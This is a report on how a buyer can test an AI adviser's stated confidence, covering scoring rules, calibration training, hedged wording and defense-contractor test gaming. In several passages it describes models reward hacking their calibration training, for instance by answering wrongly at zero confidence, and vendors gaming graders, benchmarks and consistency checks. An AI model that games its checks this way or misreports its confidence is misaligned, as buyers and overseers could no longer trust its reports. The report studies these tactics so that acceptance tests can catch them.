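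For forecasts made in sequence, Haghtalab and colleagues propose calculating the error on a random subset of about half the forecasts. A forecaster who can't tell which past errors will count gains little by offsetting them. Under this measure, honest forecasting is optimal up to a constant factor.

Later work found further obstacles. U-calibration measures how much someone could lose by trusting the forecasts, whatever decision they face. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) shows that this measure can encourage forecasters to exaggerate their uncertainty, and that counting only a random subset of forecasts does not remove the incentive. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that no measure in this setting can be exactly truthful while also giving correct forecasts an error close to zero and systematically wrong ones a large error.

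### Why the Brier score rewards honest confidence

A scoring rule is proper if the best expected score comes from stating the true probability. The Brier score has this property. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the adviser states q, its expected score is:

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

The adviser cannot change the first term by adjusting its confidence, and the second is zero only when q = p. If the adviser is 70% likely to be right, its expected score is 0.21 when it says 70% and 0.25 when it says 90%.

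Small changes to a rule can remove this property. Suppose a contract averaged the absolute gap between q and y instead of the squared gap. If an adviser had a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% would give an expected gap of 0.42, but stating 100% would give 0.30. A vendor would then train its adviser to claim certainty whenever it was more likely right than wrong.

The drawback of proper rules is that an honest adviser doesn't score zero. Model A is perfectly calibrated and still has a Brier score of 0.21, so a buyer can't treat the score as a measure of miscalibration alone. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore call proper rules truthful but incomplete.

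A proper scoring rule rewards honest confidence only for the questions on the test and the answers the adviser gives. If a vendor trains Model A on 600 of the ministry's 1,000 questions until it answers them correctly with 100% confidence, its Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.084 and its ECE stays at 0. On new questions, its Brier score would still be 0.21.

An adviser can also get a perfect score without giving any useful answers. If it answers every question with "Unknown" at 0% confidence, and the grader marks those answers wrong, its Brier score and ECE are both 0. This adviser would meet the ministry's second condition, which sets no minimum accuracy.

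### Training models on their own confidence

Developers have recently begun to use proper scoring rules as training rewards. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model only for correct answers, which gives it no reason to state its confidence accurately. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) describes a method that asks a model for its confidence in an answer it has already given, then rewards it using the logarithmic score, another proper rule. *ConfTuner* (2025) adapts the Brier score to fine-tune how a model expresses its confidence in words.

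In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model for correctness and calibration together. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between the model's confidence and that 1 or 0. They started with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six question sets it had not trained on, including SimpleQA and school arithmetic.

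The table below also gives the AUROC on HotpotQA, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model A's AUROC would be 0.5, no better than guessing, and Model B's would be about 0.80.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other sets | ECE, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
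| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a simple add-on to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 53.9% | 0.38 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The last model would pass the ministry's limit on HotpotQA. It also learned to separate right answers from wrong ones, though only a little. Its Brier score was 0.21, while a model that always stated 62% would have scored about 0.235 on that test. The add-on in the third row is closer to Model A. It cut the ECE from 0.37 to 0.10 but barely improved the separation of right answers from wrong ones, and its Brier score of 0.24 was no better than a constant guess would get.

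Some of the gain carried over to the six other sets, where the ECE was 0.21, about half the base model's. That is real improvement by this report's definitions, but 0.21 is still four times the ministry's limit. A vendor could truthfully report the 0.03, while officers who asked other kinds of questions would get an error closer to 0.21. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the error on unfamiliar tasks is often still high.

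They also tried a version trained on mathematics after a warm-up on 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty. On questions outside mathematics, it had the lowest ECE of all the methods they compared, at 0.18, but also the lowest accuracy, at 43.8%, compared with 47.8% for the untrained model, so a buyer that looked only at ECE would have picked the least accurate model.

The result depends heavily on the balance between the two parts of the reward, correctness and the Brier score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small models with different mixtures of the two in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. With the Brier score alone, accuracy on easy mathematics problems fell to 0.03%, against 95% for a model trained on correctness alone. The model had learned to give wrong answers with zero confidence, which earns the best possible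 Brier score.

A short calculation shows when adding a reward for correctness prevents this. Suppose the developer multiplies the Brier part by a weight k. A model that answers honestly with a probability p of being right expects:

p − k × p × (1 − p)

A model that answers wrongly on purpose and states 0% confidence scores 0. With k = 1, answering honestly scores p², which is never below 0, so the model always does at least as well by trying. With k = 2, answering honestly scores p × (2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half, so the model does better by answering wrongly on purpose whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right.

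Tan and colleagues found this pattern on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs. The table shows the accuracy of a model with 3 billion parameters.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score, k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and Brier score, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

With k = 2, the relative loss was largest on the hard questions, as the calculation predicts. But the effect varied a lot between datasets. The model lost almost no accuracy on one set of mathematics problems, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero on another. Tan and colleagues don't know exactly when the problem appears.

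Researchers are still changing these rewards. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, also uses the confidence a model expresses while it is reasoning. A vendor working under the ministry's contract could cut the measured error by raising k, but this would also remove some answers the adviser could have got right.

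## When is a model's stated uncertainty only wording?

Staff officers will more often read an adviser's doubts in words than in percentages, and US federal policy already asks for such words. One of the two principles that OMB tells agencies to write into contracts requires a language model to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". An inspector who read some answers and looked for any admission of doubt would be applying that sentence literally. A vendor could satisfy the inspector in several ways:

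- Print a standard disclaimer under every answer, such as "This answer may contain errors."
- Put a hedge such as "probably" into every answer.
- Attach a fixed confidence figure, such as 70%, to every answer.

All of these are cosmetic uncertainty, meaning hedges or confidence statements that do not vary with how likely the model is to be right. An officer who reads that the bridge limit is probably 60 tons and that the form number is probably 12 can't tell which one to check.

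A vendor can make a model express uncertainty by adding one sentence to its standing instructions. OMB lets agencies request the instructions that govern how a model responds to incomplete or contradictory information, so an agency that asks would find that sentence, but not a habit the model acquired in training. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models reported 94% confidence in their own explanations on average, regardless of how good the explanations were.

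### Comparing hedged and unhedged answers

The ministry can detect uncertainty that is only wording by sorting a model's answers into hedged and unhedged groups and counting how many in each are right. For example, two hypothetical advisers could each answer 200 questions, hedge 100 of the answers and get 140 right overall, but differ in how many of their hedged answers are right.

| | Unhedged answers right | Hedged answers right |
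|---|---|---|
| Adviser with cosmetic hedges | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Adviser with informative hedges | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

The first adviser's hedges carry no information, because its answers are 70% likely to be right with or without them. An officer using the second adviser can rely on the unhedged answers for routine matters and look up the rest. An inspector who only counted hedges would rate the two advisers equally.

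The two groups will rarely match exactly, even if the hedges mean nothing. With 100 answers in each and a true accuracy of 70% in both, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.7 × 0.3 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 points

A 40-point gap is therefore clear evidence, but a 10-point gap could easily be due to chance. The ministry would need about 340 answers, half of them hedged, for a 10-point gap to be twice its standard error. A vendor can weaken the test by making its adviser hedge rarely. If the adviser hedges only 50 answers in 1,000, the standard error is again about 6.5 points. If it hedges every answer, the ministry has no unhedged answers for comparison and should treat that as a failure.

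A vendor can also pass by making the model hedge based on a question's topic rather than the model's uncertainty. If an adviser does worse on unusual equipment and adds "probably" to every answer about it, its hedged answers will be less accurate on average than its unhedged ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, warn that models may learn shortcuts like this and copy the style of uncertainty without their hedges reflecting their actual uncertainty. The hedge then gives officers only information they could have guessed from the question. The ministry can check for this by comparing the accuracy of hedged and unhedged answers within one topic.

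### Asking the same question again

A second check compares the hedge with how much the adviser's answers vary. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, ask a model the same question 20 more times and record the share of new answers that do not contradict the first. This share is the model's consistency. They also estimate the answer's decisiveness, which is the probability that a reader would give the claim from its wording alone. The two numbers give a faithfulness score:

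Faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − consistency|

Suppose the adviser answers that the bridge limit is 40 tons, and 12 of the 20 repeated answers agree, so its consistency is 0.6. A flat "The limit is 40 tons" has a decisiveness of 1 and scores 0.6. "The limit is probably 40 tons" scores 1 if readers take "probably" to mean 60%. A doubtful answer that readers put at 20% scores 0.6, the same as the flat one, so the measure penalizes too much hedging as well as too little.

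This check needs no answer key, so the ministry can run it on questions whose answers nobody has verified. It also comes closer to measuring honesty, because it compares the adviser's words with its own behavior. But an adviser that repeats the old manual's 60 tons every time, without a hedge, will pass this check even though the figure is wrong. Comparing answers with an answer key catches that error, so the ministry needs both checks.

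A vendor could defeat the second check by setting the adviser's temperature close to zero. The model then gives almost the same answer every time, so its consistency is near 1 and an unhedged statement looks faithful. The ministry therefore has to control the temperature itself, or at least reword the question between repeats.

### How faithfully do models hedge?

Yona, Aharoni and Geva tested five models from Google and OpenAI on two sets of factual questions. They sorted the answers into ten groups by consistency and averaged the faithfulness scores, weighting each group equally. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5. Without special instructions, the five models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 and did not hedge, even when their answers varied a great deal. An instruction to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on questions about obscure subjects.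 Adding worked examples to that instruction lowered the same model's score to 0.53. When told to hedge, the models often hedged answers they gave consistently and stated inconsistent ones flatly.

The 0.5 baseline can mislead a buyer, because an adviser that hedges every answer identically scores much higher. If every answer carries a phrase that readers take to mean a 50% chance, the gap between decisiveness and consistency is 0.45 in the lowest and highest groups and 0.05 in the middle ones. The average gap is 0.25, so the adviser scores 0.75, higher than every model in the 2024 study. An adviser that wrote "It's a toss-up, but" before every answer would meet a contract requirement of 0.70 on this metric.

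Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, ran the same kind of test on 16 models and ten question sets. Average scores were 0.36 to 0.54 without instructions and 0.50 to 0.62 with the best simple prompt for each set. They then gave the models standing instructions that describe the model as highly sensitive to its own uncertainty and supply examples of hedges. On questions about obscure subjects, GPT-4o mini's score rose from 0.57 to 0.75. In 83% of comparisons, human judges preferred the new answers to those from a simple instruction to hedge. The preference is encouraging, but a score of 0.75 alone doesn't show that the hedges became informative.

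Methods meant to match confidence to accuracy can also make the wording less faithful. In the same study, two such methods cut GPT-4o mini's score on the obscure questions from 0.57 to 0.13 and 0.21. A vendor that tuned its adviser to a numerical calibration target could therefore make the adviser's wording a worse guide to its confidence.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, allow that a model might use hedges in its own way. It might write "perhaps" where a person would write "surely", and a buyer could still decode it if the usage were stable. For 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they calculated the average consistency of the answers containing each phrase. These averages barely differed. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the spread across phrases was 8% of their average, so if that average were 80%, a typical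 phrase would be only about 6 points from it. The order of the phrases by consistency was fairly stable across question sets, but for most models this was largely because hedged answers differed from unhedged ones. Without the unhedged answers, the rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39.

A buyer should therefore put more trust in whether a model hedges than in which hedge it uses. Liu and Cohan also tried MetaFaith-style instructions on four models, and the phrases became harder to tell apart in every case. A drift toward middling hedges would produce both this result and a higher faithfulness score.

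Training works better than instructions. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each training question and measured how well they agreed. They added a matching hedge to each answer, such as "likely" for 55% to 70% agreement, and fine-tuned three small models on the hedged answers. Scores rose from about 0.52 to between 0.71 and 0.79, and accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points.

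Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, rewarded models for stating a confidence that matched their consistency, and gave extra weight to answers where the model judged its own faithfulness accurately. A separate model then turned the numbers into words. Two models with 8 billion parameters scored 0.82 and 0.83 across ten question sets after training on only one, while GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70 with MetaFaith instructions. The researchers used a refined version of the score, so the 0.75 benchmark for a uniform hedge may not apply exactly. But their plot of stated confidence against consistency showed a close match at low and high levels, which a uniform hedge could not produce.

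The small models still answered only 41% and 57% of the questions correctly, compared with 69% for GPT-5 and 78% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ministry would have to weigh higher accuracy against more informative statements of uncertainty.

A vendor can also add the hedges after the model has answered. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a method that rewrites answers so that their wording fits a separate confidence estimate. The method's most reliable estimate comes from sampling many answers to each question, which takes a lot of computation. A vendor would have a reason to use this estimate during the acceptance test and one that needs less computation in service, so the ministry should test the system with the same sampling it will use when answering officers.

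### Tuning to an AI grader

Reading thousands of answers is slow, so a ministry may use another language model to score whether each one "expresses appropriate uncertainty". The grader sees only a question and one answer. From these, a model or a careful human reader can judge whether a hedge sounds suitable for the question, but not how often the adviser is right when it hedges or what it would answer if asked again.

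The score a grader gives depends partly on how answers are worded. Suppose it approves 90% of answers that mention a limitation of the evidence and 60% of those that don't, regardless of whether the answers are right. An AI adviser that mentions a limitation in 30% of its answers scores 69%. If the vendor makes it mention one in every answer, its score rises to 90%, which is above a pass mark of 85%.

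As with MASK's judge, the vendor can run such a grader privately and train the adviser on the phrasings it scores highest. Repeated rounds will favor wording the grader overrates. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning tends to make a model's outputs less varied, and that the usual faithfulness measures don't penalize a repeated hedge. The adviser may therefore end up putting the same polished caveat in every answer.

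In a safer design, the grader rates only how decisive the wording is, and the ministry compares that rating with the answer key and the repeated answers. But the grader can be poor at this too. Liu, Yona and colleagues inserted hedges into 300 answers and compared graders' ratings with people's ratings of the same phrases. The grading setup from the 2024 study had a correlation of 0.21 with the human ratings. The best combination of model and instructions they found reached 0.67, which still leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. Yona, Aharoni and Geva had reported that their grader's average scores generally agreed with human judgments, so a grader can agree with people on average and still misread individual answers.

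A vendor could exploit the remaining errors by finding phrases that the grader rates as tentative but officers read as firm. The ministry can limit this by having some of its own officers rate a sample of the delivered adviser's answers.

### Can a warning on every answer still help?

Reducing users' reliance on a model is useful only if they rely less on its wrong answers than on its right ones, and a uniform warning gives them no way to do that. A vendor could reply that the warning still protects users because people trust fluent answers too much, and user research gives this some support. Yona, Aharoni and Geva cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) as evidence that uncertainty expressed in ordinary language can reduce over-reliance on language models. Eikema and colleagues cite the same experiment, along with work by Steyvers and colleagues (2025), for the view that hedges help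 users decide how far to trust an answer.

Wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that began "I am certain it's" 96% of the time, compared with 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's". All the rates in the paper's list are multiples of 4%, as they would be with 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases may be due to chance.

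These rates allow a rough comparison for the 200 answers, of which 140 are right. As in the earlier example, an officer gains 1 unit by relying on a right answer and loses 3 by relying on a wrong one.

| Wording | Right answers relied on | Wrong answers relied on | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am certain it's" on every answer | 134 | 58 | −38 |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" on every answer | 6 | 2 | −2 |
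| "Certain" on the 100 answers that are 90% right, "not sure" on the 100 that are 50% right | 88 | 12 | +54 |

The vendor is right that the uniform warning avoids most of the loss from uniform certainty, but only because officers then ignore the adviser. The ministry could have had the same result without buying one. If a wrong answer loses only 1 unit, uniform certainty gains 77 units and the warning cuts that to 3. The informative hedges do well because officers can use the good answers and skip the doubtful ones.

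The calculation assumes that officers react to a warning the same way each time. An officer who has seen "I'm not sure" on a hundred answers, most of them right, may stop reading it, and the figures in the second row would move closer to those in the first. The vendor could also choose a milder warning. "I'm fairly sure it's" produced the same 68% reliance as "I would answer it's", which contains no explicit hedge. A vendor could therefore put the milder warning in every answer and satisfy an inspector without making officers any more careful.

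A ministry worried about false answers might ask the adviser to decline when unsure instead of hedging. Yona, Geva and Matias simulated a model that is wrong on 25% of questions and has a typical ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. To cut its error rate to 5% by declining, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. An informative hedge keeps those answers available to an officer who has time to check them.

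## What have defense contractors done when they knew the test in advance?

Weapons makers have known their tests in advance for much longer than AI developers have. A defense contract usually states the performance the buyer requires and how the buyer will check it, so a contractor can spend years preparing. Official investigations of six cases found that some contractors and their customers used something special for the test, arranged favorable conditions, relaxed a limit the product could not meet, analyzed only part of the data, or recorded false results. In three of the cases, the buyer's officials helped shape the test.

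### Special ammunition for a rifle test

Colt's began making M16 rifles under an Army contract in March 1964. The acceptance test included a limit on the cyclic rate, which is how fast the rifle fires on automatic. Colt's tested with cartridges containing an extruded propellant called IMR, at first the only kind the military accepted for this ammunition. During 1964 the Army switched to ball propellant, which made the rifle fire faster. A Colt's representative had warned a military coordinating committee that March that ball propellant pushed the rate above the limit.

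In 1967, a House Armed Services subcommittee led by Richard Ichord investigated the M-16 rifle, which troops in Vietnam were reporting had serious malfunctions. According to the *Report of the Special Subcommittee on the M-16 Rifle Program* (1967), Colt's told the Army that more than half of its rifles would fail the cyclic rate test if it had to use both propellants, IMR and ball. The Army let it test with IMR alone. By September 1966, troops in Vietnam had used about 99 million rounds, of which 89 million contained ball propellant. The subcommittee concluded that officials as senior as an assistant secretary of defense had knowingly accepted rifles that would not pass the approved test.

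The Army set up its own panel, which reviewed more than 3,500 documents and answered the subcommittee point by point. The U.S. Army's *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968) agreed with that conclusion and found nothing to refute it. It also described a second concession, a June 1964 waiver that let Colt's deliver rifles that fired up to 900 rounds a minute. The panel found no test evidence to support the change. So the Army raised the firing-rate limit and also kept the ammunition most likely to exceed it out of the test.

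The panel and the subcommittee disagreed about how much harm ball propellant did. The subcommittee called it the major contributor to malfunctions in Vietnam. The panel agreed as far as the total number of malfunctions was concerned, because a high firing rate makes the rifle fail to feed new rounds. But the panel said the most serious malfunction, a spent cartridge stuck in the chamber, came from poor cleaning, worn parts and corroded chambers. If the panel was right, a test with the troops' own ammunition would have exposed the excessive firing rate but perhaps not the stuck cartridges.

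The panel also rejected the charge that the Army's failure to correct the ammunition "borders on criminal negligence". Since the Army was judging itself, its agreement with the finding about the acceptance test is more credible than its denial of negligence. Unlike a vendor that hides a weakness, Colt's told the Army about the problem, and the panel found that the contractors had cooperated fully in correcting faults.

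Other checks worked badly too. The subcommittee found that nobody tightened quality controls until a government inspector at the Colt's plant read newspaper reports of malfunctions, about six months after the project manager had received official notices. The inspector then checked barrel chambers more strictly, and too many failed. The Army also sent 12 rifles with chrome-plated chambers to Vietnam to test whether the plating reduced jams. By May 1967, a visiting technical team could find only two of them and could learn nothing useful. A buyer that relies on field experience to make up for a weak acceptance test has to keep track of the product.

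### A gun that needed an independent test

The Sergeant York was a radar-directed gun meant to protect Army units near the front from helicopters and other aircraft. To field it quickly, the Army let research, testing and production overlap. According to *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* (1983), by GAO (now the Government Accountability Office), the Army abandoned its planned reliability tests when the contractor, Ford Aerospace, delivered an unacceptable prototype. The contractor and the Army's project manager then jointly directed some tests, which GAO described as a departure from normal procedure.

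Congress had meanwhile created an independent testing office in the Pentagon. Its director, John Krings, wrote to a congressional critic of the gun about the Army's June 1985 live-fire trials in New Mexico. He said their limitations "were and still are significant" for anyone who wanted a fair evaluation (Los Angeles Times, 1985).

Congress made further funding conditional on Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger certifying that the gun met or exceeded the performance specifications in its contract. Krings's office instead evaluated whether the gun protected troops in simulated combat. Time quoted him as saying that, as tested, it "was not operationally effective" at that job. Weinberger canceled the gun in August 1985. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that he suggested it might have been flawed from the start, because its cannons could not reach Soviet helicopters armed with modern missiles.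 A gun can meet every specification in its contract and still have that flaw if the helicopters improve after the drafters set the specifications.

The Sergeant York program ended despite favorable test conditions, but only after a test by people outside the program established the weapon's weakness. The Pentagon had spent $1.8 billion by then. The Los Angeles Times' *Research, Testing, Production Phases Overlap* (1985) cites critics who said the Pentagon could have avoided some of that expense if it had not resisted creating the independent testing office.

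### Where the Army aimed

The Bradley is an armored vehicle that carries infantry squads into combat and supports them there. In live-fire tests, crews shoot real weapons at a real vehicle to learn what would happen to it and to the people inside. James Burton, an Air Force officer who monitored the Bradley's tests for the Defense Department, clashed with the Army over how it ran the first phase.

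GAO compared the monitoring official's evaluation with the department's report to Congress. The official wrote that most antiarmor weapons did considerable damage and that the ammunition stored on the vehicle was a major hazard to the crew. He also said that the Army had avoided catastrophic losses by aiming shots away from critical areas. He judged the vehicle mainly by casualties per shot, while others looked at damage to the vehicle. These measures can differ widely because a shot can leave only a small hole in the armor and still injure everyone behind it.

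GAO found in *Bradley Vehicle* (February 1986) that the first phase of testing did not give a realistic picture of the Bradley's vulnerability or likely casualties. The Army had collected too little information, left expected casualties and catastrophic losses out of its report, and set test conditions that made the vehicle look less vulnerable.

Engineers may learn more by aiming away from the ammunition, because they already know that a direct hit on stored missiles can destroy a vehicle, and a vehicle that burns can't be used for later shots. GAO concluded that the tests gave some insight into the vehicle's vulnerability, but that a proper assessment also required critical data from the Army's computer models. Aiming away from the ammunition makes sense if the tests are meant to study particular kinds of damage, but not if the Army or Congress uses the results to estimate how many soldiers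 would survive, because enemy gunners don't avoid the ammunition.

The number of shots was a separate problem. In *Bradley Vehicle Test Plans* (1987), GAO objected that the next round of tests would not include a statistically significant number of shots from some weapons the Bradley was likely to face. Suppose that one hit in five from such a weapon would destroy the vehicle. Five random hits would all miss the fatal spots about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), and the vehicle would seem to have survived the weapon. With 20 hits, the probability falls to about 1%.

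An unrepresentative test can still reveal a fault, even when its score is misleading. GAO's *Army's Modifications To Improve the Bradley Fighting Vehicle's Survivability, Reliability, and Performance* (1987) reports that, based on the test results, the Army decided to change where the Bradley carries its ammunition.

### Twelve seconds of a missile test

In the 1990s, the Pentagon paid several companies to develop an interceptor that would hit enemy warheads above the atmosphere. The interceptor had to tell a warhead from decoys, and Boeing's subcontractor TRW wrote software to do that. In June 1997, a flight test gathered data on whether the companies' sensor and software could tell them apart. Boeing and TRW reported that the test had achieved its main objectives, though they noted some abnormalities in the sensor.

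GAO examined these claims in two reports in 2002. According to Fox News's summary of the findings, the contractors had analyzed only about 12 of more than 60 seconds of data because of sensor malfunctions and other problems. They left out data from near the end of the flight, when the software began to identify a decoy as the warhead, and called the sensor's performance excellent.

There can be good reasons to discard data from a faulty sensor, but a real interceptor would have the same faulty sensor, so the discarded seconds were evidence of how the whole system would perform. A vendor could do something similar with the invented ministry's AI adviser. Suppose the adviser answers 780 of 1,000 benchmark questions acceptably, and the vendor excludes 100 responses because they ran past the time limit or had the wrong format. If only 10 of those were acceptable, the score rises from 78% to 770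 out of 900, or about 85.6%, which is above the ministry's pass mark. The excluded failures still matter because they would leave an officer without a usable answer, even if the vendor classed them as technical.

The alleged deception was not proven. Nira Schwartz, an engineer TRW had fired, sued the company, alleging that it had faked work on the project. The Justice Department decided not to join her suit. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Antimissile Test Report Faulted* that GAO found no fraud and said the contractors' reports, taken together, conveyed the results and the limitations, but faulted their imprecise, favorable language. The Pentagon and the contractors called the findings irrelevant because the Pentagon had since chosen another company's design.

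Government supervision was also weak. According to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002), the Pentagon's project office relied on Boeing to oversee its own subcontractor. The Pentagon's missile agency later dismissed the fraud allegations by citing an engineering team's review, but the team had not checked whether the data were accurate or the software could distinguish a warhead from a decoy. A buyer that asks experts to review a vendor's analysis should find out whether the experts reran it.

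### False records

In two other cases, staff recorded results that the tests had not produced. Northrop made guidance components for nuclear-armed cruise missiles and a sensor assembly that helps stabilize the Marine Corps' Harrier jet. Two former employees, Leocadio Barajas and Patricia Meyers, sued the company in 1987 under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf over fraudulent claims for payment. The Los Angeles Times' *Northrop Faked Missile Tests, U.S. Says in Suit* (1989) reports their allegation that a plant manager took part in improper testing and that their complaints were ignored. The Justice Department has since used the Act in cases over contractors' self-reported cybersecurity scores.

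A former Northrop engineer admitted helping to falsify vibration test results for 189 of the Harrier assemblies, for which the government had paid $1.6 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Guilty Plea Made in Defense Fraud Case*. In February 1990, Northrop pleaded guilty to 34 counts of making false statements, 23 about the cruise missile and 11 about the Harrier, and paid a $17 million fine.

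The public record of who knew about the fraud is incomplete. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that, as part of the plea agreement, prosecutors dropped charges against two senior executives, so the accusations against them never went to trial. Prosecutors had accused the two of conspiring to supply guidance parts containing a fluid that would freeze at temperatures in which the contract required the parts to work. GAO (1992) notes that part of the plea agreement was under seal.

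The Bradken case lasted longer and seems to have involved one person. Bradken ran a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, that cast steel parts for Navy submarines. The Navy specified the strength and toughness of the steel, and the foundry's own laboratory tested it, sometimes at minus 100 degrees Fahrenheit. Elaine Thomas, the foundry's director of metallurgy, changed the results of tests the steel had failed. According to the Justice Department's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022), she did this over 32 years, for parts that went to 30 submarines. She pleaded guilty to fraud, and a judge sentenced her to 30 months in prison.

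Investigators could reconstruct the fraud because the laboratory kept its original records. They compared these records with the certified results and found false results for 240 productions of steel, nearly half of the high-yield steel Bradken made for Navy submarines, HeraldNet reported. A laboratory employee had noticed altered test cards in May 2017. Naval Today reports that court filings contain no evidence that Bradken's management knew of the fraud before then. Bradken paid about $10.9 million to settle the civil claims and entered a deferred prosecution agreement.

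A little independent testing would probably have exposed this much sooner. If 45% of the productions were substandard and the Navy had retested ten at random, the chance of drawing only good steel would have been 0.55¹⁰, or about one in 400. The Navy could have kept the same specification and added a few tests that Bradken's laboratory did not control.

### The buyer's interest in a pass

In several of these cases, both the vendor and the buyer wanted a high score. Goodhart's point that authorities like to show they have met their own targets applies to a military service that has promised Congress a new weapon.

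One reason is that the buyer may already be committed to the purchase. In November 1986, GAO estimated that the Army would have bought 5,000 of its planned 6,882 Bradleys by the time the live-fire tests ended in 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986). A bad result then would have meant costly repairs to thousands of vehicles and questions about why the Army had bought them. Another GAO report that month, *Bradley Vehicle* (1986), says that the Army suspended the second phase of testing because of a disagreement with the Defense Department.

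The threat of losing future sales may also deter a contractor less when the buyer has no other supplier. After Northrop pleaded guilty, the Air Force suspended the division that had faked the tests from government contracts. But Northrop was the only maker of the Harrier's stabilizing sensor, so the Marine Corps had to ask for a waiver to buy $300,000 worth of replacements, according to the Los Angeles Times editorial *The Real Cost of Cheating* (1990). A contractor in that position can expect to keep some business even if the buyer catches it cheating.

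Officials may also have a personal stake. Major General Lynde commanded the Army Weapons Command while it negotiated the first Army contract for the M16, and he took a job with the rifle's producer when he retired. The House subcommittee called this at least unethical. The U.S. Army's panel disagreed and said that the job did not appear to break any law or regulation. Neither account shows that the prospect of a job changed a decision.

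A buyer may also have a good reason to accept a product that fails its test. The Army's panel argued that the M16 gave American units far more firepower despite its malfunctions, and that it helped them repel attacks. A commander who had to choose between an imperfect rifle now and a better one in two years might reasonably have taken the first. The Army could have made that choice openly by testing with ball propellant, recording how many rifles failed and telling units what to expect. Because it tested only with IMR, the rifles appeared to pass normally, and officers further down the chain of command had no reason to expect trouble.

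The ministry could face the same pressures with its adviser. If it has already connected the software to its logistics system and trained thousands of staff to use it, an official who reports a score of 82% against a pass mark of 85% will be unpopular. The easiest response would be to agree with the vendor that some of the failed questions were unfair. Some may well be, as OpenAI's audits of programming benchmarks suggest. But if the ministry reviews only the questions that the adviser failed, the score can only go up. It should review a random sample that includes questions the adviser passed.

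### Why the cases give no rate

These six cases are known because someone exposed them, so a buyer cannot use them to estimate how often contractors game their tests. Six exposed cases would imply about 12 in total if investigators exposed half of all such cases, and about 300 if they exposed one in 50. A buyer cannot tell from the cases which figure is closer, and calculating a rate would also require a count of the contracts on which nobody did anything wrong. The six are also only a selection of the known cases.

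Official statistics have a similar gap. When a congressman asked about procurement fraud among the 100 largest defense contractors, GAO's 1992 reply covered only cases that had ended in a conviction, a civil settlement or a judgment. It left out unreported fraud and most of the conduct this section describes. For example, nobody went to prison for testing M16s with the wrong propellant or for aiming test shots away from the Bradley's ammunition.

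The routine acceptance process alone did not reveal the problem in any of the six cases. Employees or former employees exposed the problems at Northrop and TRW, and a laboratory worker spotted the altered cards at Bradken. The monitoring official and Krings worked for the buyer's department but outside the program they were judging. Colt's itself told the Army. This pattern may partly reflect selection, because a fault that an inspector catches on the factory floor rarely leads to a congressional report.

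The cases also can't show that knowing the test caused the failures. The Sergeant York might have been a poor weapon under any testing arrangement, and Bradken's steel would have been just as weak if the laboratory had reported it truthfully. Advance knowledge made it easier to hide a weakness or avoid looking for it. The cases don't show that secret tests would have worked better, either. A rifle maker needs to know what ammunition the rifle will fire to design it properly.

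### What carries over to AI

Most of the mechanisms have a close counterpart in the purchase of a language model.

| Mechanism | Defense case | What it could look like with the ministry's adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Special product for the test | Colt's tested rifles with a propellant that troops in Vietnam rarely got | The vendor runs the test with web search switched on, but the ministry's network has none |
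| Favorable conditions | The Army aimed away from the Bradley's critical areas | The test has only short, neutral questions and no pressure from a superior officer |
| Criteria relaxed after a failure | The Army raised the M16's permitted rate of fire | The ministry lowers the pass mark from 85% to 80% when the adviser scores 82% |
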